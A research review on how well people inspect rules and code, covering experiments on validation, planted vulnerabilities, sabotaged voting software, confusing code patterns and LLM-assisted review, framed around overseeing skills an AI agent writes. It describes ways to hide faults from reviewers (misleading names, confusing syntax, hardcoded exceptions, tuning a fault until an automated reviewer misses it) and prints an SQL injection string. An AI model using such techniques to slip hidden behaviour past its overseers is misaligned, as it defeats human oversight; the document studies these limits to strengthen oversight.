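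The rise from 45% to 65% between the two experiments is smaller than it looks, because participants in the later one chose between two answers instead of three, so random guessing would score 50% instead of 33%. If people either knew an answer or guessed at random, they knew about 18% of the answers in the capture-the-flag experiment and 30% in the later one. This comparison is rough because the rules and the participants also differed, and affirmation bias means that guesses aren't random.

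The routes people drew show some of what went wrong. In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the rules they were supposed to obey. When the rules were invalid, people who wrongly approved them were *more* likely to have drawn routes that obeyed the rules than people who correctly rejected them. A participant could understand the rules well enough to draw three winning routes that obeyed them, then wrongly conclude that no losing route existed. Another, with a poorer understanding, could correctly reject the same rules because of a losing route that the rules actually forbade.

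Hurley and colleagues didn't find the affirmation bias in their accuracy figures, since whether the rules were valid had no significant effect on how often people were right. Having to produce examples may have weakened the bias, but the group that simply answered didn't have to produce any. The smaller number of judgements may also explain the result. One participant used a strategy that goes against the bias, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and checking whether the rules would stop it. The researchers suggest testing people whose jobs involve finding edge cases, such as lawyers and forensic accountants.

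### Why form mattered for one task and not the other

Tambwekar and Gombolay found a large effect of form and Siu and colleagues found none, most likely because the tasks differed. To predict the car's next move, a person considers one situation and answers three questions in the right order. A tree lays out that path, while a paragraph makes the reader find the sentence that applies. To validate rules, a person has to consider every plan the rules allow, and none of the formats list those plans. Translating a formula into English makes each rule easier to read, but most of the work is figuring out which plans the rules allow and checking them.

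Earlier experiments with formal notations fit this explanation. In one cited by Siu and colleagues, students in a course on specification were right 89% of the time when recognizing symbols, 79% when interpreting logical implications and 63% when interpreting incomplete operations. Siu and colleagues also reanalyzed data from Greenman and colleagues, whose participants checked whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula. That task is closer to prediction, and people did better at it, though they still had more trouble recognizing a mismatch than a match.

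The two experiments also had different baselines. The driving experiment scored each person's improvement over their own earlier predictions, which removes much of the difference between strong and weak participants. Siu and colleagues compared raw accuracy, which was so low that their experiment had little chance of detecting a benefit from a better format.

Statistical power is a weaker explanation. The driving experiment had about 58 people for each form. The capture-the-flag experiment had 62 people making 30 judgements each, for a total of 1,860. If the three formats had equal shares, each had about 620 judgements, and a simple calculation suggests that a gap of eight percentage points would usually have shown up. The real threshold is higher, because judgements by the same person, or about the same case, tend to be similar. The tree's lead over modified text in the driving experiment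 was 1.3 questions out of four, or about 31 percentage points, and Siu and colleagues would probably have noticed a gap that large. Their experiment could still have missed a modest effect of format on validation, so "no detectable effect" doesn't mean that the formats are equal.

Finally, the experiments used different kinds of tree. Each path through the driving tree ends in an action, while the nodes of the capture-the-flag tree were statements about the timing of events. Some participants found the capture-the-flag tree the hardest format and others found it the easiest. An experiment that gave the same people both tasks on the same policy would distinguish between these explanations.

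### Wording, size and irrelevant detail

Two texts in the same language can also differ in logical form. Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, compared several standard ways of arranging the same logical statement. For example, a shop could write a refund rule as a list of sufficient cases:

> Pay if the refund is under $50 and the item came back, or if the refund is under $50 and the account is in good standing.

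Or it could write a list of requirements:

> Pay if the refund is under $50, and either the item came back or the account is in good standing.

The two rules give the same result in every case. Logicians call the arrangement in the first quotation disjunctive normal form, and researchers have often assumed it is the easiest for people to read.

Booth and colleagues tested people on policies for highway driving, emergency triage and a hand game called chopsticks. They presented each statement in English as an indented list, described a situation and asked whether the agent would take a certain action. Each participant answered 60 questions. Some policies were deliberately bad, such as one that has a car merge left when another vehicle is there, so people had to read the rule and couldn't rely on common sense about driving.

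Disjunctive normal form was not significantly easier to understand than the other logical forms. The formal properties that people associate with readability didn't predict comprehension well. The subject matter, the length of the statement and the use of negated connectives ("not both of", "neither of") had significant effects. The researchers had planned to test two more logical forms but dropped them after pilot studies, because they produced statements so long that participants refused to engage with them.

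This suggests that comparisons of forms should hold size constant. A decision tree can also become long, because it may have to repeat a question in several branches. The driving policy was too small for this to matter, but the tree might lose its lead in a policy with thirty questions.

Earlier comparisons of diagrams and rules also found no format that was consistently best. Booth and colleagues describe one study in which 51 non-experts did better with decision tables than with trees or rules, and two others whose results favored trees over rules. The researchers used different measures, including accuracy, speed, confidence and people's own sense of understanding, and some studied experts.

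What an explanation leaves out may matter as much as its arrangement. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) tested simplified explanations of decisions made with answer set programming, a way of writing programs as logical rules. Grouping irrelevant details together made people significantly more accurate, and removing those details made them significantly faster.

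The simplification keeps what matters for a given set of expected problems. This helps people understand a procedure's normal behavior, but it can hide exceptions. In the refund example, an account number that affects one customer in 100,000 could easily look irrelevant. A summary that dropped it would be quicker to read but would omit the one line that someone looking for an exception needed to find.

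### Seeing the workings and missing the mistake

The apartment-price experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues come closest to testing whether people notice faults. In the first, people who saw the formula's workings were less likely to correct its inflated price for an apartment with too many bathrooms.

The formula overpriced the one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment because it added 350,000 dollars for every bathroom, or 1.05 million dollars in total. It didn't account for how unusual such an apartment is. Participants who could see the formula's workings had the information they needed to spot this mistake. Participants corrected the formula by giving a lower price of their own, but those who saw the workings stayed closer to its inflated price.

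This result held up when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices closer to the US median. It did not appear in a third experiment, where 1,000 people first had to write down their own price for every apartment before they saw any formula. The difference may be due to the figure people started from when they gave their final answer. In the first two experiments they had just estimated what the formula would predict, and those who could see its workings had estimated it well, so they started from a figure that was too high. In the third experiment they started from their own guess. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the fourth experiment nobody had to estimate the formula's output, and the harm from visible workings still appeared unless a note pointed out the unusual layout.

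Showing people a procedure's workings can therefore do harm, but the harm is avoidable. Reviewers might do better if they wrote down what a procedure should do in a few unusual cases before reading it. The experiments didn't test this advice on skills written as prose or code, but following it takes little effort.

The study's design also offers an argument for readable procedures. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the apartments with too many bathrooms because they could read the formula and see where it would go wrong. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the formula helped the researchers find a weakness, but it hindered participants who were trying to price apartments. Whether a readable procedure helps may depend as much on the reader's task as on their expertise.

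None of these experiments asked readers to find a rule that someone had deliberately hidden. The invalid rules in the capture-the-flag game contained real faults, but nobody had written them to look harmless. The bathroom problem was a weakness of a simple formula, and the researchers measured whether people adjusted a price, without asking them to flag a fault. There is therefore no detection rate or false alarm rate for hidden behavior in any of the forms. (Researchers have planted faults in real code, but those experiments usually don't show the same procedure in other forms.)

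The experiments also don't cover the whole ranking of prose, code and networks, because no participant had to read the weights of a neural network. The closest substitute is the group that saw apartment prices without the formula, who had nothing to inspect.

### Language models in place of human readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, especially if the readers have to be programmers. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, proposed a cheaper substitute. One language model reads a program and explains it in plain language, without programming jargon or line-by-line instructions. Another model, which sees only the explanation and a description of the programming language, tries to write the program again. A third checks the explanation for jargon. The score is the similarity in behavior between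 the original and the reconstruction:

score = B(program, rebuild(explain(program)))

B is 1 if the two programs behave identically and 0 if they behave as differently as possible. The researchers used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, for every role. They had it rebuild each program five times and kept the best result.

The researchers tested the score on ten ordinary C programs, for tasks such as sorting and finding prime numbers, and on programs for the same tasks that had won a contest for unreadable code. All the ordinary programs scored 1 and all the contest winners scored 0.

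A subtler test used policies for a strategy game. The researchers added lines to the programs that didn't change what they did. For 20 policies that a computer had written, the share of matching actions fell from 0.945 to 0.866 with 10 extra lines, and to 0.732 with 23. A randomly chosen different policy from the same collection scored 0.733, so with 23 extra lines the explanation preserved nothing that distinguished the policy from others. For policies written by people, the share fell less, from 0.98 to 0.85 with 71 extra lines.

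The experiment shows that clutter can keep GPT-4 from understanding a program even when every line is visible. Bashir and colleagues tested no human readers, and they still regard studies with people as the gold standard. A model may know a game far better than a beginner does, so a policy that is clear to the model could confuse the beginner. A stronger model might also rebuild the contest winners correctly, which would raise their scores without making the programs any easier for people to read.

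The score also shares a weakness with tests of prediction, because it would hardly fall if the explaining model left out the exception for customer 80417.

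## Experiments on finding planted faults in code

Software researchers need to know where a program's faults are to calculate a detection rate, so they either plant faults or choose a program whose faults they already know. They then count how many the reviewers report. Most reviewers in these experiments are working programmers reading ordinary languages such as Java and Python, unlike the members of the public who priced apartments or predicted a car's next move.

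In 2013, a research team hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. It had seven known vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can exploit. None of the developers found all seven, and more experienced reviewers weren't necessarily more accurate or effective. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the apparent difference in skill may come from how readily people report a flaw. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) cites this experiment for its warning that manual review can be impractical, because it may take several reviewers to find a vulnerability.

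### A familiar attack and an unfamiliar one

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) tested how well developers find a very common type of vulnerability, in which a program uses outside input without checking that it is safe. Of the 146 participants, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. Each participant reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a Java program for managing employees' vacations, without knowing that the study was about security.

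Eighty participants received a version with an SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases, and the program built its query by pasting in whatever employee number it received:

```
"SELECT * FROM tblemployees WHERE employeeID='" + employeeID + "'"
```

Someone who enters `' OR '1'='1` instead of a number turns the condition into "the employee number is blank, or 1 equals 1", which is true for every employee. The other 66 participants received a version that used a whole number without checking its range, so a negative number worked in the user's favor. For example, in the invented line `days_left = days_left - days_requested`, a request for −5 days of vacation adds five days to the balance.

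After the review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming the type, and let those who had missed it look again.

| Vulnerability | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (80 people) | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 |
| Unchecked number (66 people) | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 |

With the warning, the total share who found the vulnerability rose to 81% for the SQL injection and 32% for the unchecked number. Most people with the unchecked number never found it, even though the lines on their screen contained everything they needed to find it.

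Braz and colleagues attribute the gap to how visible the attack is. SQL injection appears in textbooks, and many participants recognized it on sight. To find the other flaw, a reader has to think of the attack, much as a participant in the capture-the-flag experiment had to think of a losing plan. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment had only one example of each flaw, and the surrounding code also differed.

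The researchers had also planted an ordinary programming bug, which 76 of the 146 participants found. Finding it had no significant relationship with finding the vulnerability, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people missed the vulnerability. Years of professional experience didn't predict who found it either. People were more likely to find it if they reviewed code often or said they thought about vulnerabilities while writing their own.

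The effect of the warning is harder to judge because no group took a second look without one, so some of the 20 extra finds might have come from rereading the code. But nobody found the ordinary bug on the second look, which suggests that the warning changed what people looked for. One participant said, "In the first review I was more inclined to look for code correctness."

Every copy of the program contained a vulnerability, so the experiment can't show how many people given the same warning would have reported a vulnerability in code that had none. Some probably would have, since several people who missed the unchecked number said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

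### Asking reviewers to look for security problems

In their 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues randomly assigned 150 participants to different instructions before a single review, which avoids the problem of the second look. The code was a 160-line Java change that handled website registration, and it had two vulnerabilities. When a database query failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method of scrambling data that attackers can now defeat.

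One group received no special instructions. Another learned that the researchers were interested in security and received a definition of a vulnerability. Two more groups received the same information and a checklist.

| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (33 people) | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems (41) | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist (35) | 46% | 57% |
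| The same, with a 7-item checklist (41) | 46% | 68% |

Only one of the people without instructions noticed the password in the log. That person worked at a bank that warns its staff about logging sensitive data.

Braz and colleagues summarize the effect of the instructions as an eightfold increase in the probability of detection, but the figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of people who succeed with the number who fail. Without instructions, 8 people found at least one vulnerability and 25 found neither. In the three groups asked to focus on security, 84 people found at least one and 33 found neither:

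(84 / 33) ÷ (8 / 25) ≈ 8

The share who found something tripled, from 24% to 72%. The 2021 report that developers were seven times more likely to find the SQL injection also uses an odds ratio; the share who found it was about three times as high (65% against 21%).

A threefold gain is still very large for one extra instruction. It also means that when few people find a flaw during ordinary review, many of the others could have found it but were busy judging the structure or style of the code. The experiment doesn't show whether people told to look for vulnerabilities overlook more of the ordinary bugs, because the researchers had removed other problems from the code. A reviewer of the refund rule might also need a different instruction, such as to look for any customer who gets special treatment.

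Neither checklist made a significant difference, even though the longer one included an item for each planted vulnerability and the shorter one left out everything irrelevant to the code. Participants had to work through the items, and the software warned them about any they had left unresolved.

Participants' comments suggest why. Of the people who missed the MD5 flaw despite having a checklist, most of those who explained themselves said they lacked the knowledge. One wrote, "I wasn't aware that MD5 was this vulnerable." Someone who believes that MD5 is strong will tick a checklist item on whether the program uses a strong algorithm. Many of the people who found the flaw already knew about it. A few people said they had read the checklist only after finishing the review, or had ignored it.

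Checklists could still be useful despite this result. In the two checklist groups combined, 63% of people found the MD5 flaw, compared with 61% of those who had only the instruction. With 76 people in one group and 41 in the other, the uncertainty in that difference is about 18 percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a worthwhile benefit. The comparison also measures only what a checklist adds when people are already thinking about security. A checklist might do more for reviewers who would otherwise have no instruction.

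### How many reviewers it takes

If a single reviewer often misses a fault, the obvious remedy is to use several. Let p be the chance that one reviewer finds a particular fault. If one reviewer's miss makes another's no more likely, the chance that at least one of n reviewers finds it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Applied to the detection rates from the two experiments by Braz and colleagues, the formula gives:

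| Fault and instructions | One reviewer | Three reviewers | Number needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection, no instructions | 65% | 96% | 3 |
| Unchecked number, no instructions | 21% | 51% | 13 |
| Password in the log, no instructions | 3% | 9% | 98 |
| Password in the log, told to look for security problems | 46% | 85% | 5 |

The estimate of 98 is very rough because only one of 33 people found the flaw, and the true number could be below 20 or in the thousands. Even so, asking five people to look for security problems is clearly better than asking dozens to review the code in general.

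Using an average detection rate in this formula overstates the chance of finding harder flaws. Across both versions of the vacation program, 45% of participants found the vulnerability at first, and at that rate five reviewers would have a 95% chance of finding it. But five reviewers would have a more than 99% chance of finding the SQL injection and only a 70% chance of finding the unchecked number.

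The assumption of independence can also fail, because colleagues often share training and habits. In an extreme case, everybody at 21% of companies might know to check for negative numbers, and nobody at the other 79%. Thirteen reviewers from the same company would then do no better than one, because they would all agree. Independence would hold reasonably well if a company picked reviewers at random from a large pool, even if some of them were much better than others.

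Adding reviewers also adds false alarms. If thirteen reviewers each wrongly flag 5% of harmless changes, independently of one another, about 49% of harmless changes will get at least one false alarm, and somebody has to sort those from the real faults. In the 2013 experiment, true and false reports were linked, so choosing the reviewers who find the most faults may also mean choosing those who raise the most false alarms.

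### Faults that someone meant to hide

Braz and colleagues modelled the faults they planted on published examples of common programming mistakes and placed them in otherwise tidy code, without trying to conceal them. Their experiments therefore test whether reviewers catch accidental faults. The experiment using the web application with seven vulnerabilities tests much the same thing.

In a 2003 exercise for a graduate course in computer security, pairs of students spent two weeks planting hidden faults in a voting-machine program of about 2,000 lines of Java, as if a corrupt organization had paid them to rig it. Each pair then had one week to audit the versions of two other pairs. They knew the original program, but the rules forbade them from comparing the files directly.

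One pair's code gave a party extra votes only on terminals numbered above two, because the pair expected testers to use no more than two machines. Another pair's code acted only after voters had cast a certain number of ballots. It identified the favored candidate by a number calculated from the name, so a search for the name would find nothing. A subtler change made the program treat two candidates as the same person if one's name began with the other's full name, and give all their votes to one of them.

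Two pairs audited each rigged program. Both pairs found the hack in about two cases out of three, and only one pair found it in all but one of the rest. The hack that both pairs missed was a setting that cut off communication between the voting terminal and the machine that checked voters' PINs. An average pair therefore found about five hacks in six. If the pairs' misses were independent, both pairs would miss roughly one hack in 36, but a single such miss in a single class is too little evidence to say whether they were.

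These students did far better than most of the professionals who reviewed the vacation program. But they knew that somebody had sabotaged the code, remembered what it looked like before, had days to study it, and worked in pairs, so their success doesn't mean malicious faults are easier to find than accidental ones. Even with those advantages, some pairs found a suspicious change but misjudged what it would do.

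Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner ran a review that comes closer to testing code written to be inspected. *The Ka-Ping challenge* (Financial Cryptography, 2013) reproduces Wagner's account of it. The program was Pvote, voting software that Yee had made as secure and as easy to verify as possible. Yee and Wagner then deliberately added a bug and asked reviewers to find it. The reviewers had a document that argued in detail that the program was safe, and they could question its makers.

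Yee and Wagner chose a bug that election officials' usual test, casting at least one vote for each candidate and checking the totals, would miss. Testing the doctored refund rule on a small sample of customers could miss its fault in the same way. The reviewers knew that a particular 100-line region contained at least one bug. Yee and Wagner told the reviewers to treat them as adversaries who might lie, but promised to answer truthfully any question whose answer the reviewers could check mechanically or against an independent source.

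Wagner later posted a reconstruction of the doctored code as a public puzzle, but he doesn't say in his account how many of the original reviewers found the bug or how long they took. The exercise is therefore a good design for measuring how often people detect hidden faults, but it has no published detection rate. An overseer would have to lower any rate measured this way, because real auditors seldom know that a fault exists, let alone which 100 lines contain it.

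Pvote was clear code to which somebody added one bad change, so the review tests whether reviewers can find sabotage in otherwise clear code. A program whose author wrote every line to mislead would be a harder test, and an agent that writes its own skills could in principle produce one.

### Reviewing with an AI assistant

Many reviewers now start from an automatic review by a language model. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested whether this helps. In their experiment, 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs in which the researchers had planted 48 issues. Each developer worked under up to three conditions:

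- no automatic review
- a review by ChatGPT, using GPT-4
- a review that identified every planted issue, which the researchers wrote and presented as automatic

Developers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised. They reported more low-severity issues with its help than people working alone did, but no more high-severity ones. Even the complete review saved them no time, because they had to interpret each comment and check it against the code. Neither kind of automatic review made them more confident.

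Most of the planted issues concerned maintainability, and logic errors and other functional defects made up 22% in Java and 36% in Python, so the result is weak evidence about security flaws. GPT-4 is also much less capable than current models, and a newer one would probably find more of the serious problems by itself. The complete review partly approximates that improvement, but even it did not save time, which suggests that checking somebody else's findings takes substantial effort.

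Tufano and colleagues also found that developers who worked alone commented on widely varying parts of the code, while those who started from an automatic review concentrated on the places it pointed to. This result matters more for hidden faults, because the benefit of adding reviewers depends on their looking in different places. If thirteen people all start from the same automatic review, they may miss the same things, and the formula for independent reviewers will overstate what they achieve. An attacker could also run the same tool in advance and rewrite the hidden fault until the tool no longer commented on it. A simple precaution would be for reviewers to write down their own findings before reading the automatic review, although Tufano and colleagues didn't test this.

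Developers may not like that precaution. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment with two versions of an AI assistant at WirelessCar, a Swedish company. One presented its review at the start, and the other answered questions. Developers generally preferred the review at the start, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The same arrangement narrowed people's attention in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, so, as in the driving experiment, people may not perform best with the version they prefer.

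AI now writes much of the code that people review, and people read code differently when they believe AI wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organizations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as written by an AI tool and attached an invented prompt. Only some participants saw the label on any given passage, so differences in the code couldn't explain the result.

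Participants spent longer looking at passages with the AI label, up to 60% longer for more complex code. The distance their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, stayed about the same. Twenty of the 32 said they judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. Fourteen used the attached prompt, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues didn't count how many faults participants found, and told them beforehand that they wouldn't assess performance. The extra time might have helped participants find more faults, or they might have just looked longer at the same lines.

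Models can also review code without a person. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT with human reviewers on 179 real code changes. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the improvements that the human reviewers had suggested. It also raised many issues that they hadn't, and about 40% of those were meaningful. Because the overlap was so small, using both could catch more problems than using either alone, provided they review separately. But nobody knew the full list of problems in these changes, so the study can't give a detection rate for ChatGPT or the human reviewers.

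*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports very small experiments with known answers, each using five Python functions with one planted bug apiece. When the bugs were textbook errors, such as a leap-year rule that mishandles century years, Anthropic's Claude found all five in every run. When a bug broke an unstated convention of a specialist field, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and on which of four models reviewed the code. The code in the hardest cases was conventional and its logic was sound, so a reader who didn't know the convention had no sign that anything was wrong. The refund function's unstated rule on shipping is similar, since neither a person nor a model could check it without first learning the shop's policy.

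## Experiments on how programmers understand code

Some pieces of code are much harder to understand than others of similar length. In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (2019), Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues asked 63 people to read Java methods (named units of a program) of 30 to 70 lines, taken from ten real systems. The researchers scored each reading from 0 to 1, combining correct answers with speed. The easiest method averaged 0.74 and the hardest 0.06. When five experienced developers later tried the hardest one, four gave up after about five minutes. The result of comparing prose with code of the same length could therefore depend on which code the experimenter picked.

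### How readers work through code

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, review the main accounts of how programmers understand a program. Programmers can work upward, figuring out what single lines do and grouping them into larger steps, or downward, guessing the program's purpose and looking for code that fits the guess. In practice they mix the two. They also use the names of functions and files, and the calls between functions, as shortcuts for deciding where to look.

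In the doctored refund function, a reader working upward reaches `customer_id == 80417` and has to ask what it is for. A reader working downward already knows the shop's rule, so she expects a test for 50 dollars and a referral to the manager. Once she finds both, she may move on without checking what else is in the code, much like the people in the capture-the-flag experiment who stopped at one winning plan.

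The shortcuts can also fail when a file's name is misleading. A reader who follows names connected with refunds may never open a file called `shipping_labels.py`, even if it contains the exception, and the person hiding the exception can choose the file's name.

Telling reviewers to read every line would avoid both problems, but it would take a lot of time. Qiao and colleagues cite estimates that developers already spend 52% to 70% of their time understanding existing code.

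### Small patterns that people misread

Reading every line also helps only if the reader understands each line correctly. In *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017) tested how often programmers misread small pieces of C. They picked 19 suspicious patterns from the winners of a contest for unreadable C programs, and wrote pairs of tiny programs with identical output, one with the pattern and one without. Each of 73 programmers worked out the output of 84 of these by hand. Fifteen patterns caused significantly more mistakes than their plain equivalents, and the researchers named these "atoms of confusion".

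One of the programs contained these lines:

```c
#define M1 64 - 1
V1 = M1 * 2;
```

C replaces `M1` with the text `64 - 1` before doing any arithmetic, so the second line becomes `V1 = 64 - 1 * 2`. Multiplication comes first, so the result is 62. Most readers would take `M1` to be 63 and expect 126. The plain version of the program contained the expanded line. This pattern had an effect size of 0.36, on a scale where 0.1 is small and 0.6 very large. The worst pattern was a number with a leading zero, such as `013`, which in C is base 8 for eleven. Writing `11` instead raised the share of correct answers by 60 percentage points.

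Gopstein and colleagues then gave 43 people longer programs from the same contest, either intact or with the patterns replaced. People who got the cleaned-up version were five times as likely to work out the whole output correctly, and gave up a quarter as often. Both versions of each program behaved the same, so the difference came from how the code was written. Langhout and Aniche (2021), in *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, repeated the first experiment in Java with 132 students. Seven of the 14 patterns they tried made mistakes more likely, by factors from 2.7 to 56.

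These patterns are common outside contests. Gopstein, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects*, found millions of them in 14 popular C and C++ projects, and NYU's *What makes confusing code so confusing?* (2018) reports an average of one every 23 lines. According to *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (2026), changes that fixed bugs were 1.25 times more likely than other changes to remove one of these patterns. The link is modest, and may partly arise because fixing a bug often means rewriting the code around it.

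Professionals seem to misread these patterns much less often than students do. In *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code* (Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues, 2020), five students and nine professionals talked through eight snippets each. The students got 14 of their 40 answers wrong, and the professionals got 3 of their 72 wrong. The 2017 participants were mostly students, so the effect sizes from that study probably don't apply to experienced reviewers.

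The interviews also showed that a programmer can give the correct answer while misunderstanding the code. One snippet used the condition `0 && 1 || 2`. In C, `&&` means "and", `||` means "or", 0 counts as false and any other number as true. One professional believed that C applies these operators strictly from left to right, and he correctly concluded that the condition is true. C actually groups `&&` first, which gives the same result here. For `2 || 1 && 0`, however, his rule would have given false, while the right answer is true.

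Python has the same grouping rule, so a refund function could exploit this mistake:

```python
if approved or amount < 50 and returned:
    return "pay"
```

Python groups the last two conditions together, so the function pays an approved refund even if the customer never returned the item. Someone who groups the conditions from left to right would think every payment requires a return. She would still predict most refunds correctly, because most customers who get a refund send the item back.

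### Names that inform and names that mislead

The project's page, *Existence Experiment*, explains that the 2017 experiment called all its variables V1, V2 and so on to keep names from helping anyone. Scalabrino and colleagues cite an observational study of 28 developers, by Roehm and colleagues, which found that meaningful names and consistent naming help developers understand code. All five developers whom Scalabrino and colleagues interviewed mentioned the quality of names. Two disliked names in the hardest method, such as `areTablesIdentifiers`, which they thought could mislead a reader.

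The interviews don't establish what makes a name good, though. One developer found the names in another method clear, while a second disliked them. In the larger experiment, people were slightly less likely to say they had understood a method if its names were longer or used words with many meanings. Both correlations were only 0.12, where 1 is perfect, and people can think they have understood a method when they haven't.

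A misleading name does the most harm to a reader who works from the top down. If the refund function calls `is_preapproved(customer_id)`, she may trust the name and not open that function. If it were called `f7`, she would have to open it to learn what it does, and would find the account number. Descriptive names therefore help a reviewer of honest code, but a dishonest author can use them to hide things. Neither Roehm's study nor Scalabrino's changed the names while keeping the code the same, so their results don't show how many faults a misleading name would conceal.

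### Complexity scores

Many teams score code automatically to try to spot code that will be hard to understand. One well-known score, cyclomatic complexity, is roughly the number of decisions in a piece of code plus one. Scalabrino and colleagues tested 121 such measures, most based on the code itself and some on its documentation or its reader. They collected 444 readings of 50 methods. After each reading, the participant said whether they had understood the method and, if they had, answered three questions about it.

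None of the measures predicted understanding well. Of the 73 left after the researchers removed near-duplicates, 51 had no correlation with any measure of understanding. The strongest correlation was 0.16. Combining the measures helped a little, but the best model for predicting whether a reader would get at least two of the three answers right was wrong a third of the time. How well people understood a method depended slightly more on the person than on the method.

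This doesn't prove complexity is harmless. The researchers left out very short and very long methods, which makes any effect of size harder to detect. They asked what a name meant or what a call was for, which a reader can answer without following every branch. Questions about the output for particular inputs might have shown a stronger link with complexity. Even then, a complexity score would be a poor guide to hidden faults, because adding `or customer_id == 80417` to the refund rule raises it by one point at most.

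Participants often wrongly believed they had understood a method, which is the more worrying result for oversight. They said they understood in about 69% of readings. In about 20% of all readings, they said so but got at most one of the three questions right, so nearly three in ten claims of understanding were mistaken. In the interviews, three of the five developers said they understood the method that participants had most often misjudged, but when one of them was asked to describe it precisely, he realized he didn't know why it contained a loop. Asking reviewers to explain a procedure in detail would take little effort and might expose some of these mistakes.

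### What brain imaging adds

Brain imaging lets researchers measure how people read code without relying on the readers' own judgement. According to *Source Code Comprehension* (2023), Siegmund and colleagues ran the first experiment in which people had to understand code inside an fMRI scanner. The scanner tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, which rose in several regions during the task. Peitek and colleagues later combined scanning with eye tracking, which lets researchers relate brain activity to the code a person is looking at.

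Other researchers have measured the brain's electrical activity, which changes faster than blood oxygen. *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity* (2024) reports a distinct response at the front of the head when programmers look at atoms of confusion. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) found that language models rated the same code as improbable that disturbed people's brain signals. A model would be less useful as a second reviewer if it misread the same lines as people, but rating code as improbable isn't the same as misreading it.

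*Program Comprehension Does Not Primarily Rely On the Language Centers* (2023) argues from brain imaging that people understand code mostly with parts of the brain outside the language centers. Results about code may therefore not apply to prose, which is a reason to test prose instructions separately.

No brain scan can show that a reader has understood a program correctly, because the same brain region takes part in many kinds of thinking, and more activity may mean either useful effort or confusion. Someone who confidently misreads `64 - 1` may show no sign of trouble. *Source Code Comprehension* describes the field's achievements so far as little more than initial findings.

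### How far to trust these experiments

Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner (2022), in *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments*, reviewed 95 experiments published between 1979 and 2019. They found that the designs varied greatly and that there was little basic research on whether results from different designs are comparable. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) lists four common ways to measure comprehension: asking people questions about the program, asking for their opinions, such as a better name for a function, asking how confident they are, and asking them to change the code.

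Replications don't always succeed. *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* used the same code as an earlier experiment but tested Bachelor's students instead of Master's students, and didn't confirm the earlier results.

The samples and materials also limit what overseers can conclude. Most of Scalabrino's participants were Bachelor's students, so professionals might do better. The 2017 experiment used snippets of only a few lines, which makes inspection look easier than it is because participants didn't have to find the important file among many. The findings on confusing patterns have the firmest support, since those experiments compared programs with the same behavior and counted how often participants gave the correct output.

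### Code that an AI wrote for its reader

People who ask an AI for code usually know what they asked for, but they may not have worked through the code they got. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 that tried to measure how much understanding these people lose have measured quite different things.

Of these experiments, *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) comes closest to testing inspection. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java method alone and another with an AI chat assistant, and only read the description of a third task. The researchers then planted faults, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and asked the participants to find them. They planted four in each of a participant's two methods and five in a prepared solution to the third task.

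| Code | Faults found | Average time | Share of marks that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Written with AI | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

An overseer reading a skill that an agent wrote for itself is in a similar position to the programmers in the last row, but the text is much longer and the overseer doesn't know whether it contains a fault. AI also wrote two of the three prepared solutions, so the drop from 80% to 67% has more to do with the code being unfamiliar than with who wrote it.

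Memory explains part of the advantage. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in their own methods, compared with 34% in the methods they wrote with AI. A reviewer might get much of the same benefit by comparing a skill with an earlier version she trusts, though Oertel and colleagues didn't test this.

They also asked participants to rate their understanding. Of the 33 participants, 18 gave the same rating to both methods they had written, even though people on average found fewer faults in the one written with AI. The ratings were still somewhat informative, since an extra point on the five-point scale was associated with about 20% less time per fault found.

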